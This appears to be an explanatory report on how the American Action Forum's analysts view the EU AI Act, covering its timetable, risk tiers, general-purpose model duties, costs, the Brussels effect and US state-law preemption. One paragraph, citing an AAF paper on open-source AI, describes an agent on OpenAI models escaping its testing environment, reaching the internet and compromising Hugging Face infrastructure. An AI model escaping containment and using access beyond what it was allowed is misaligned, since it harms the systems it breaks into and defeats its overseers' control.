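# The American Action Forum on the EU AI Act and transatlantic AI regulation

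## The American Action Forum and the European law it examines

The American Action Forum (AAF) is a center-right policy institute in Washington that publishes short analyses of economic and domestic policy for Congress, the press and the public. The EU AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. American companies build many of the systems it governs, so people in Washington cite the Act when arguing for or against a similar US law. AAF's analysts lean against one. They have written little directly about the Act, only one section of a primer from June 2023, more than a year before the law took effect.

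AAF was founded in 2009. Its president, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, once directed the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates what legislation will cost. Much of AAF's output resembles that agency's work and consists of budget estimates, tallies of regulatory costs, and primers on pending bills. AAF describes its purpose as promoting "innovative, free-market solutions." Its board includes several former Republican officeholders, among them Senator Norm Coleman, Governor John McKernan, and Representative Kevin Brady. AAF takes no policy positions as an organization, and the views in its papers belong to the experts who write them, so "AAF argues" is shorthand for what a named analyst argued on a particular date.

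AAF describes itself as independent of any political group. Its sister organization, the American Action Network, is an advocacy group that has spent heavily in support of Republicans in Congress and that Coleman has led. AAF is a 501(c)(3) charity, and American law does not require such charities to publish their donors' names. AAF names no donors in its description of itself, so that description does not show whether technology companies help fund its work on technology.

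### What the Act is and whom it binds

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is an EU regulation, so it directly binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states in the same words. A directive, by contrast, sets goals that each state writes into its own law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. The Act sorts uses of AI into risk tiers, from prohibited to minimal, and attaches duties to each, with a separate set of duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models).

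Kaminski (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, traces the core of the law to Europe's product-safety regime, which also governs toys and machinery. Product-safety law applies where a product is sold, regardless of where its manufacturer is headquartered, which explains the Act's reach.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider." Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as a company, public body or person that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A California company that sells CV-sorting software to employers in Germany is a provider. The employers are "deployers," organizations that use a system in their work and have lighter duties. One product can involve two providers. If a software firm builds a patient-intake tool on another company's language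 model and sells it under its own brand, the model's developer is responsible for the model and the software firm is responsible for the tool.

The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that never sell there, if people use their systems' output there. It exempts military and national-security uses, research before a product reaches the market, and private individuals using AI for personal purposes.

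### From proposal to law

The Commission, the EU's executive, has the near-exclusive right to propose legislation and published its draft in April 2021. Morar (2024), in *AI Act's Passage and Lessons for US Policymakers*, describes that draft as wholly risk-based and built on existing product-safety law. It regulated AI by what people used it for, so a model with no fixed use had no obvious place in it. This seemed a small gap until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

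The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, then had to agree on a text. The Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, adding new duties for developers of what it called foundation models. After six months of closed talks, known as trilogues, negotiators for the two bodies and the Commission reached a political agreement in December 2023. Gibson Dunn's *EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), a law firm's alert to clients, analyzed the agreement before its final wording was published. Parliament approved the finished law in March 2024, the Council followed in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

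Four texts have been called the "AI Act": the Commission's 2021 draft, Parliament's version of June 2023, the law of 2024, and that law as amended in 2026. Kaminski notes that the provisions on general-purpose models were added late in the drafting and depart from the product-safety framework around them. Criticism of the 2021 draft may therefore not cover those provisions, and criticism of Parliament's version may concern wording that negotiators later dropped.

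### The timetable in December 2026

The AI Act imposed almost no duties when it entered into force. Its duties take effect in stages after that date, and in 2026 the EU changed several of the dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, such as social scoring; a duty to train staff who work with AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
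| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025; deadline for national regulatory sandboxes |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties first due in August 2026 |

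The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the main high-risk duties were due. Companies spent the winter unsure which date to plan for. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *2026 the year AI grows up* qualifies the August 2026 deadline with the words "at least we think so." Part of the trouble was that the technical standards providers would use to show compliance were running late.

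Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026, according to the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation. EU lawmakers presented it as a gain for competitiveness and legal certainty, according to *EU co-legislators reach provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a report from the compliance news service GRIP. The delay was settled by August. Risk Management Magazine's *What Risk Managers Need to Know About the EU AI Act* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk duties and urges companies to use the time. It estimates that most companies need 12 to 24 months to build the necessary assessments, documentation and contracts, and the postponement gives them 16. The Commission had proposed a later deadline of August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

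According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the provisional Omnibus deal also gives the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. This means the big American developers, which sell both models and the products built on them, will deal with the Commission on many questions that would otherwise have gone to national regulators. The deal also gives member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. The AI Office will run an additional sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller firms.

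The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Providers of new models have had to comply with them since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. Hackney, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice*, reports that this change has revived the American argument about how far European rules should shape what US technology companies do.

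### What AAF has written, and about which law

The American Action Forum (AAF) was writing about European technology rules before there was an AI Act. Its press list includes a March 2021 primer on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle content, and an April 2021 piece on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special duties on large platforms it designates as "gatekeepers." AAF wrote about the DMA again in April 2022, after European legislators had agreed on its framework, and in March 2024, when the gatekeepers' duties took effect.

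In the American Action Forum's *EU Space Act Seeks to Scrub Foreign Competition*, published in August 2025, Fred Ashton, AAF's director of competition policy, examines a proposed European law on satellites and other space activity. He argues that the proposal, like the DMA, sets different rules for non-European firms, through "arbitrary satellite constellation thresholds" that put American operators at a disadvantage. The piece is a fair guide to how AAF's analysts tend to read EU legislation, but it is weak evidence of what they would conclude about the AI Act, because most of that law's duties depend on what a system is for, regardless of who makes it or how large the maker is.

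AAF's work on AI itself mostly concerns American policy. The earliest item, *Artificial Intelligence*, is a primer by Will Rinehart, then AAF's director of technology policy, which warns that premature regulation would hurt innovation. It is undated but appears to predate the Commission's 2021 proposal. Joshua Levine, a technology analyst, started a tracker of federal AI bills on 1 December 2023, about a week before the EU's political agreement. Angela Luna, who has written much of AAF's AI work since, published a *Primer* on the Biden Administration's approach to AI in late 2024. The AI Act had been in force for several months by then, but the *Primer* covers American executive orders, federal agencies, and the more than 500 AI bills that states had introduced in two years. Luna sets out a choice for the incoming Trump Administration between one comprehensive federal framework and a sector-by-sector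 approach. This resembles the choice Europe had just made, though she does not draw the comparison. Her early 2026 review, *The Next Phase of AI*, concentrates on infrastructure and the Trump Administration's executive actions.

AAF also keeps a guide to this work, the *Compendium of AAF Insights on Artificial Intelligence*. It is undated but must be from 2025 or later, since it includes a piece on Trump's second term. It sorts the papers under five themes: competitiveness, governance, intellectual property, market dynamics and the safety of young users. None of the entries concerns the AI Act. The teasers on AAF's press list between December 2020 and July 2026, a period that covers nearly all of the Act's history, don't mention it either. The teasers are only a sentence or two long and often cut off, so a paper on another subject could still include a paragraph on the Act. But AAF has no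 known assessment of the law as adopted in 2024, or of the 2026 amendments.

Levine wrote the American Action Forum's *Primer* on AI governance frameworks, which a press release from the Forum dates to 21 June 2023. He compares six approaches to regulating AI, from the voluntary principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to China's binding rules on generated content. He divides them broadly into flexible frameworks, which deal with harm after it occurs, and precautionary ones, which try to prevent it. He places the AI Act in the precautionary group, with China's rules.

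Levine was describing Parliament's version of the Act. He writes that Parliament "is considering a draft compromise," which was already slightly out of date, since Parliament had adopted its position a week earlier. His summary of the high-risk category also matches Parliament's text. It includes the systems that large social media platforms use to recommend content, which Parliament had added to the Commission's list and negotiators removed before the law was final. Levine was therefore assessing one side's opening position in the trilogues, six months before the deal. His account of how the Act treats risky systems, including his claim that they would need regulators' approval before release, has to be checked against the final law.

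## Risk tiers and duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets most of a company's duties by what its AI system is for. Image software carries heavy duties if it helps doctors read X-rays but no special duties if it sorts holiday photos. Villegas Bravo (2024) writes in *Summary*, a guide for the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, that the law covers everything from ChatGPT to the systems that build truck cabins. The Commission expects most AI now in use to fall into the lowest of the four risk tiers.

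| Tier | Example | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it in the EU | €35 million or 7% of revenue |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | €15 million or 3% of revenue |
| Transparency | A customer-service chatbot | Tell people they are dealing with AI; label deepfakes | €15 million or 3% of revenue |
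| Minimal | A spam filter | None specific to the tier | None specific to the tier |

Revenue here means worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. Tiers can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is high-risk and must also identify itself as AI.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on the Act's list, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The Act exempts software in those areas that does only a narrow or preparatory job, such as spotting duplicate applications, unless it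 profiles people.

### What the maker of a high-risk system must do

The provider of a program that ranks job applicants must run a risk-management process for as long as the product is on sale. The provider must identify how the program could foreseeably harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce those risks, test whether the measures worked, and repeat the process as new evidence comes in. The process must also cover predictable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading further.

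Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible," free of errors. If the program learned from ten years of decisions at firms that mostly hired men, the provider has to look for the resulting bias and correct it.

Before the first sale, the provider must write a technical file on the design, the data and the test results, and keep it for ten years in case regulators ask for it. The program must log its operation, and the provider must give employers instructions that state how accurate it is and where it fails. The provider must also design the program so that a recruiter can oversee it, which means understanding the ranking well enough to question it, override it or switch the program off. The employer must assign this oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it.

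The last step before sale is a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets all these requirements. For the ranking program, the provider does the check itself, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database. Outside bodies check only some biometric systems and products that already required an outside check.

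Levine's 2023 primer for the American Action Forum said that high-risk systems would need regulators' approval before release. That is wrong for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, and the Commission's 2021 draft already let providers assess themselves. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter by legal scholars published by Cambridge University Press, warns instead that the law leaves "critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers themselves," with too little oversight or redress. This description is closer to the text of the law than Levine's. Whether self-assessment is too weak will depend on how often national authorities inspect products already on sale, and the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

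### Models without a single purpose

A large language model can write a birthday poem, summarize a contract or rank job applicants, so no single tier fits it. If lawmakers had put every such model in the high-risk tier because someone might use it for hiring, developers would have had to manage the risks of products they had never seen. If they had left models out, the maker of a hiring tool would have had to answer for a system whose training data and weaknesses only another company knew. The Act therefore puts a separate set of duties on the model itself. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

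- document how it trained and tested the model, and show regulators the documentation on request;
- tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it as well.

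The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models because of what it calls systemic risk, meaning dangers that could spread widely across the EU, such as help with making biological weapons. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a RAND guide to the rules for US companies, describes these models as a narrower category within the general-purpose group. Their providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

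The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

Training compute is a rough proxy for danger. Regulators can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but as methods improve, developers can reach the same level of ability with less compute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) calls in its title for updating the definition as the frontier moves, and warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models. The Act already lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a full new law, and designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

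Because the duties are broad, the EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 explaining how to meet them. AP's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* (2025) says it covers transparency, copyright, and the safety and security of the most advanced models. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission offered signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal clarity, according to Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU’s Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*. Signatories include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral AI, according to TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply*, while Meta declined to sign.

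A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the Act and show regulators how it does so. Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, an article defending the rules, predicts that regulators will begin with a conversation and investigate only later. It adds that many leading developers had already published safety frameworks, so part of what the Code covers was existing practice. The Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

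### A worked example

The following example is an illustration and does not come from AAF. A developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token: about two to run the token through the model and four to work out how each parameter should change. The total is

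6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

or 3.6 times the Act's threshold. With the same training data, a model of about 111 billion parameters would land right on the line.

A US firm then builds a résumé-screening tool on this model and sells it to employers in Germany. The model's developer must notify the Commission, meet the four basic duties, and carry out the extra testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security work. The US firm, not the developer, must study how German recruiters use the tool. As the provider of a high-risk system, the firm must do everything listed above for the applicant-ranking program, including the conformity assessment. The employers must supervise the tool, keep its logs, and tell applicants that they are using it.

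The US firm cannot properly explain the tool's error rate if it knows nothing about the underlying model, so the Act requires the developer to share information. Adapting the model with some extra training would not normally make the US firm responsible for the model too. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for that at a third of the original training compute. In this case, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than a company would use to tune a model to read résumés.

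### What AAF's analysts accept and what they oppose

The American Action Forum (AAF) has no known assessment of the final Act, but its analysts' papers on American policy show what they would probably accept in a risk-based law. In an early 2026 review for AAF, Luna writes that autonomous AI systems "require further governance, liability, and monitoring frameworks." She is concerned about systems that run code, sign contracts and book transactions on their own, because liability for their errors is largely unresolved. She also wants the government to remove regulatory barriers and favors sandboxes, which the AI Act also provides for, but none of this rules out heavier duties for riskier uses.

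She objects to acting before there is evidence of harm, and makes this argument most fully about open models, which anyone can download and modify. In the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* (2026), she asks policymakers to consider the incremental risk, or the danger an open model adds to what already exists. She finds the evidence for it "limited – and in some cases speculative." She contrasts this with measurable benefits, citing a study that found proprietary models cost six times as much as open ones on average and estimated that a shift toward open models could have saved consumers and businesses $24.8 billion in 2025. That estimate is based on price differences and doesn't measure the cost of any regulation.

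The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, without requiring the kind of evidence Luna wants, and leaves the developer to argue otherwise. The case for this approach is that a dangerous model may cause harm before the evidence is available, and nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. Luna would answer that a presumption based on training compute alone will catch some harmless models.

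Luna's paper describes an agent running on OpenAI models that escaped its testing environment, reached the internet and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a proprietary model, but its safety guardrails blocked the analysis. It then succeeded with an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. Luna uses the incident to show why open models are useful. The incident also gives some support to the Act's testing and incident-reporting duties, which are meant to catch this kind of behavior in capable models. It would count as a "serious incident" under the Act only if it caused harm such as injury, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

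AAF had raised the concern about open models before. Its 2024 paper *Open-Source AI* examined a California bill that would have made developers of large models liable for open models and for versions other people built from them. Luna warned that this liability might discourage developers from releasing models openly. The governor later vetoed the bill.

The AI Act is more lenient on this point. It exempts providers of open models from the documentation duties and the duty to inform downstream companies if the license is free and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer in the worked example would not qualify by releasing the model openly. A model's risks are also harder to reduce when anyone can remove its safeguards.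 Luna's concern is therefore strongest for the largest open models and fairly weak for small ones.

### What compliance costs

The cost figures for the AI Act come from organizations other than AAF. The estimate in Mueller's press release for the Center for Data Innovation, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, works out to about €6 billion a year. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent and that a small or mid-sized company deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

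These numbers describe the Commission's draft, so they leave out the later duties for general-purpose models. The total depends on how many systems count as high-risk and how much testing and record-keeping companies would do without a law. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, a paper from the drafting period, examines the costs to individual companies. It calls the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist," but most of its criticism concerns the Commission's own estimate, and it asks the Commission for more detail. Neither side's figure measures what companies have spent under the final law.

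For model developers, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) uses a more helpful measure, comparing the cost of meeting Parliament's proposed duties with the total investment in each model. Much of the paperwork is the same whatever a model costs to train, so its share of the budget should shrink as models grow. A €400,000 bill could bankrupt a ten-person startup, but it is 0.4 percent of a €100 million training budget.

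The objection about small firms is stronger for high-risk products than for models, because small firms do build hiring tools and medical software. The Act lets them use a simplified form for technical documentation, gives them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, and sets a lower ceiling on their fines. But they still have to meet the core duties, so a small company selling a hiring tool must do much of the same work as a large one and has fewer sales to pay for it.

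Nagrath (2026) makes a different complaint in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a September 2026 article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation. Nagrath argues that American companies will bear most of the compliance costs, but does not estimate those costs. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above 10²⁵ operations, seven are American and one is European, and American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of Europe's chatbot traffic. These figures show that the burden will fall mainly on American firms, but not that the rules discriminate, since France's Mistral AI has the same duties for the same kind of model.

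Nagrath also objects that the Act bases fines on a company's whole revenue. The maximum fine is 7 percent of revenue for prohibited practices such as social scoring, and 3 percent for breaches of the general-purpose or high-risk duties. Microsoft took in $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, while its AI business was on course for $13 billion a year. A 7 percent fine would be $19.7 billion, more than the AI business takes in. A 3 percent fine would be about $8.5 billion, which is still very large relative to AI revenue, so Nagrath's objection is weaker for these breaches but still valid. Regulators must also weigh the gravity and duration of a breach, and EU competition and privacy law also base their maximum fines on worldwide revenue.

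There is also some evidence that companies are leaving the EU. The FII Institute reports that OpenEvidence, an American medical AI company, withdrew from the EU and the UK because of regulatory risk. The AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it cannot fully explain the withdrawal.

The 2026 amendments addressed the complaints about timing by postponing the high-risk duties. They also addressed some of the complaints about overlap by aligning the Act more closely with sector-specific laws, so a maker of medical devices should have less duplicate paperwork. The amendments did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the maximum fines, so they do little to address Nagrath's argument or Luna's concern about large open models.

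### The first months of enforcement

Early enforcement can test only part of this, because the high-risk duties behind Mueller's estimates are not yet in force. The Commission has started with the developers of the most capable models. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents less than four months after gaining the power to fine such developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes the newsletter.

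The Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, is still new. It elected its co-chairs on 16 November, at its second meeting, where the AI Office briefed members on enforcement. Uuk also reports that civil society groups are pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement. The Commission's mildest option is to ask questions. It can also demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, or take the model off the EU market.

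## The Brussels effect and the case against copying Europe

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world because of the importance of the EU's market. The term comes from Anu Bradford, a Columbia University law professor who wrote a book with that title. Companies that sell in Europe may apply EU rules to all their products because making separate versions costs more. Lawyers call this the de facto effect. Other governments may also adopt similar laws, which is called the de jure effect.

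The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has influenced both companies and governments abroad. Apple and Microsoft use it as their global privacy standard, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter, and governments often model laws on EU rules. In an August 2025 op-ed, Bradford argued that President Trump cannot shield American companies from foreign AI rules, and that Washington's retreat from regulating AI gives Europe a chance to lead.

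The American Action Forum (AAF) has no known paper on the Brussels effect or on whether the United States should copy the AI Act. Ashton complained that the proposed EU Space Act would put American firms at a disadvantage in Europe, which is a different concern. AAF's case against a law like the AI Act has to be pieced together from its papers on American policy.

### Companies that apply EU rules everywhere

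The de facto effect depends on a product being costly to split into regional versions, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. A developer usually trains one large model for the whole world. It cannot easily use different training data for Europe and the United States, and it gains little by guarding the model against theft in only one of them. A hiring tool is easier to split, because the seller can add an oversight screen or a notice to applicants in the European version alone. The effect should therefore be stronger for general-purpose models than for most high-risk products.

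Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* argues that the Brussels effect will be limited, although it accepts that the Act will influence AI development and inspire laws elsewhere. It defines the effect as the EU's ability to set worldwide standards on its own because its 450 million consumers attract companies, so influence alone does not qualify. The article was written while the Act was being drafted, before legislators added most of the duties for general-purpose models, so it is a better guide to the rules for hiring software and chatbot labels than to the rules for those models.

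The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) did consider general-purpose models. It predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act even at home. The first half of that forecast has held up well. Most of the large American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, though Meta did not. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it was still concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. But it also estimated that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034, which helps explain why it would stay.

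The second half is harder to confirm. A signature shows that a company intends to follow the rules for models it offers in Europe, but it doesn't show that American users get the same protections. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. This is good evidence that American companies are paying attention to the Act, but a company can mention a law to warn investors about it without changing what it sells at home.

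The Brussels Times notes that some companies have redesigned only their EU-facing services or made Europe-specific versions of their products. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, left the EU altogether. Europeans lose access to a product when a company withdraws, but neither withdrawals nor separate versions extend the rules to American customers, so both count against the de facto Brussels effect. A fuller test for high-risk products will not be possible until the obligations for them begin.

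### Governments that copy the law

Few countries have followed the EU closely. When the Kiowa County Press surveyed the field, Canada, Brazil and Peru were working on similar laws, while the UK, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had taken a less restrictive approach. Bradford, who gives a more favorable account, lists Australia, Brazil, Canada and India as working on laws to reduce AI's risks. Australia can fit both descriptions, since a government can draft an AI law without adopting Europe's tiers, and a draft may never pass.

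The EU has also been changing the model that others would copy. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* reports that state legislators on a study tour found many EU officials supported the Commission's plan to "radically lighten the regulatory load." Critics doubt that the 2026 amendments went that far. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave Brussels more time. Still, a country that had copied the 2024 text would now have duties for high-risk AI systems on a schedule that the EU has abandoned.

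*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with another account, in which the Act is one approach among several and governments learn from each other. The list of countries fits this account better than it fits the idea of a single global standard. The account also fits the mood in Washington. Jeff Le, a technology policy consultant, told the Kiowa County Press that lawmakers in both parties do not want another country's laws deciding American rules.

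### AAF's argument for lighter rules

The American Action Forum made an early version of its argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulation*, an undated column written after Stephen Hawking's death in 2018. The column calls the rush to regulate AI "overblown." The fullest recent version is *The AI Action Plan*, published in August 2025, in which Luna reviews the Trump Administration's AI strategy and asks Congress for a national framework. She never mentions the EU, but her reasons for preferring light rules would apply to a law like the AI Act.

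Luna's main reason is what she calls a pacing problem. AI changes faster than legislatures can act, so "heavy, top-down rules risk becoming outdated quickly" and may discourage experiments and investment. The AI Act's history partly supports her argument. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and the EU postponed the main high-risk duties before they applied.

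It is less clear that the Act slows much of the industry. Meyers (2025) points out in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that most uses of AI count as low-risk and face few real duties. Luna cites a study in which compliance could make up 17 percent of the cost of building an AI system. That figure depends on which rules apply and how much testing a careful company would do anyway, so it is weak evidence about the average European software firm.

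The pacing problem is also an argument against locking in a light national rule too early. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) starts from the same uncertainty about the technology and concludes that broadly overriding state AI laws is probably unnecessary for now. It proposes that Congress start with a few subjects, such as national security risks, and revisit the division of power between Washington and the states over time. Luna acknowledges the value of states as "laboratories of democracy" but does not explain how a national framework would preserve it.

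Luna also argues that a clearer federal framework would help the United States stay competitive, especially against China. Opponents of European-style rules often go further and claim that America leads in AI because it regulates lightly. AAF does not try to prove that claim in its papers on AI policy, and doing so would be hard. The economist Jason Furman writes in *Regulating AI* that the United States is well ahead of Europe "for many reasons." Europe's weaker capital markets are a likely reason, because training large models costs billions of dollars and European startups have less venture capital. The law professor Peter Salib told the Kiowa County Press that the AI Act is one factor in Europe's lag but not the only one.

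The timing also weakens the stronger claim. American companies were already ahead when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so those duties cannot have created the gap. Older laws such as the GDPR and the expectation of new rules may have contributed, but if regulation were the main cause, loosening it should close much of the gap. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy and security law, calls that idea "magical thinking." China also fits the claim poorly. Levine's 2023 primer for AAF grouped China's binding AI rules with the AI Act as precautionary, yet Luna worries most about competition from China.

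AAF's analysts also point to existing law. Luna notes that states can still use general laws against fraud, deceptive practices and civil rights violations when AI is involved. A company that uses a biased hiring program can be liable for discrimination whether or not the law mentions AI. Luna doesn't claim that such laws cover every harm. They mostly work after someone has been hurt, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked them last. The AI Act's documentation and testing duties are meant to expose such problems earlier.

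Privacy is a clearer gap. In a spring 2026 notice in its *Press Releases*, the American Action Forum observes that people increasingly want privacy laws and that every other major economy already has them. Luna would address gaps in general by adding "targeted safeguards" for specific harms. That is a reasonable reply, but its strength depends on which safeguards Congress adds, which her paper does not specify.

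### What AAF would have instead

Luna wants Congress to pass a light national framework and to add safeguards where risks are clear. She calls the Administration's Action Plan, which lists 103 federal policy actions, a good first step. She approves of its plans for infrastructure, technical standards, open models and workforce training. But she argues that only Congress, not executive agencies, has the authority to provide a durable framework.

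She is also cautious about the plan's attempt to influence states by limiting federal AI funding for those with restrictive rules. Congress often attaches conditions to federal money, but the Supreme Court has set limits. In 2012 it held that Congress could not pressure states to expand Medicaid by threatening to take away all their Medicaid funds. Conditions on AI funding could fail in court for the same reason if they leave states no real choice.

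Luna worries mainly about the number and variety of state laws. States introduced around 700 AI bills in 2024, and she fears that a patchwork would raise costs and create legal confusion, particularly for small businesses. Most bills never become law, so 700 overstates what companies face. Her worry still has some basis, as the rules for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, show. In a November 2025 notice, the American Action Forum said that California had become the first state to regulate them, renewing concerns about a patchwork. But New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The two states require different notices and reports, and California lets individuals sue while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

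Other states have added their own rules. Texas prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm or violence, the ABA Journal reports, and New Hampshire treats some harmful chatbot conversations with children as child endangerment. A small company with one chatbot and customers in all four states must check it against four laws.

The EU also worried that its 27 members would pass differing laws, and chose a single regulation partly for that reason. Luna's argument for a single national law therefore supports that choice, though her argument for light rules counts against much of what the regulation contains.

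Even in content, the gap with the AI Act is smaller than the phrase "light-touch" suggests. Luna lists risk-based frameworks among the models Congress could consider and gives hiring, lending and criminal justice as examples of high-impact uses. The AI Act's high-risk list covers the same areas. She prefers a lighter approach but doesn't rule out a risk-based one, and she accepts that autonomous AI systems need further rules. AAF also published papers on the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 and on Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, but its press notices for them contain no recommendation.

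### The fight over preemption

Congress has tried to limit state AI laws without first agreeing on a national one. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce but exempted those imposing criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

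Senators tried to save the ban by renaming it a "temporary pause," cutting it to five years, exempting generally applicable laws and tying it to new federal broadband money, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The institute objects that the ban would have replaced targeted state rules with nothing. Luna mentions the same concern in her paper, published the following month, and calls for a federal framework, which the moratorium did not include.

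The near-unanimous vote may overstate senators' support for state power. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* reads the vote as a sign of growing discomfort with centralizing authority over AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes the moratorium, attributes the moratorium's defeat to how its drafters had to fit it into a budget bill, and warns that many senators could still support a ban. Later events favor the second reading. Senator Ted Cruz promised to bring the idea back and included it in a legislative framework in September 2025.

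In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state standards. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the Administration must persuade judges to strike them down or Congress to override them. Luna had made a similar point about the Action Plan four months earlier.

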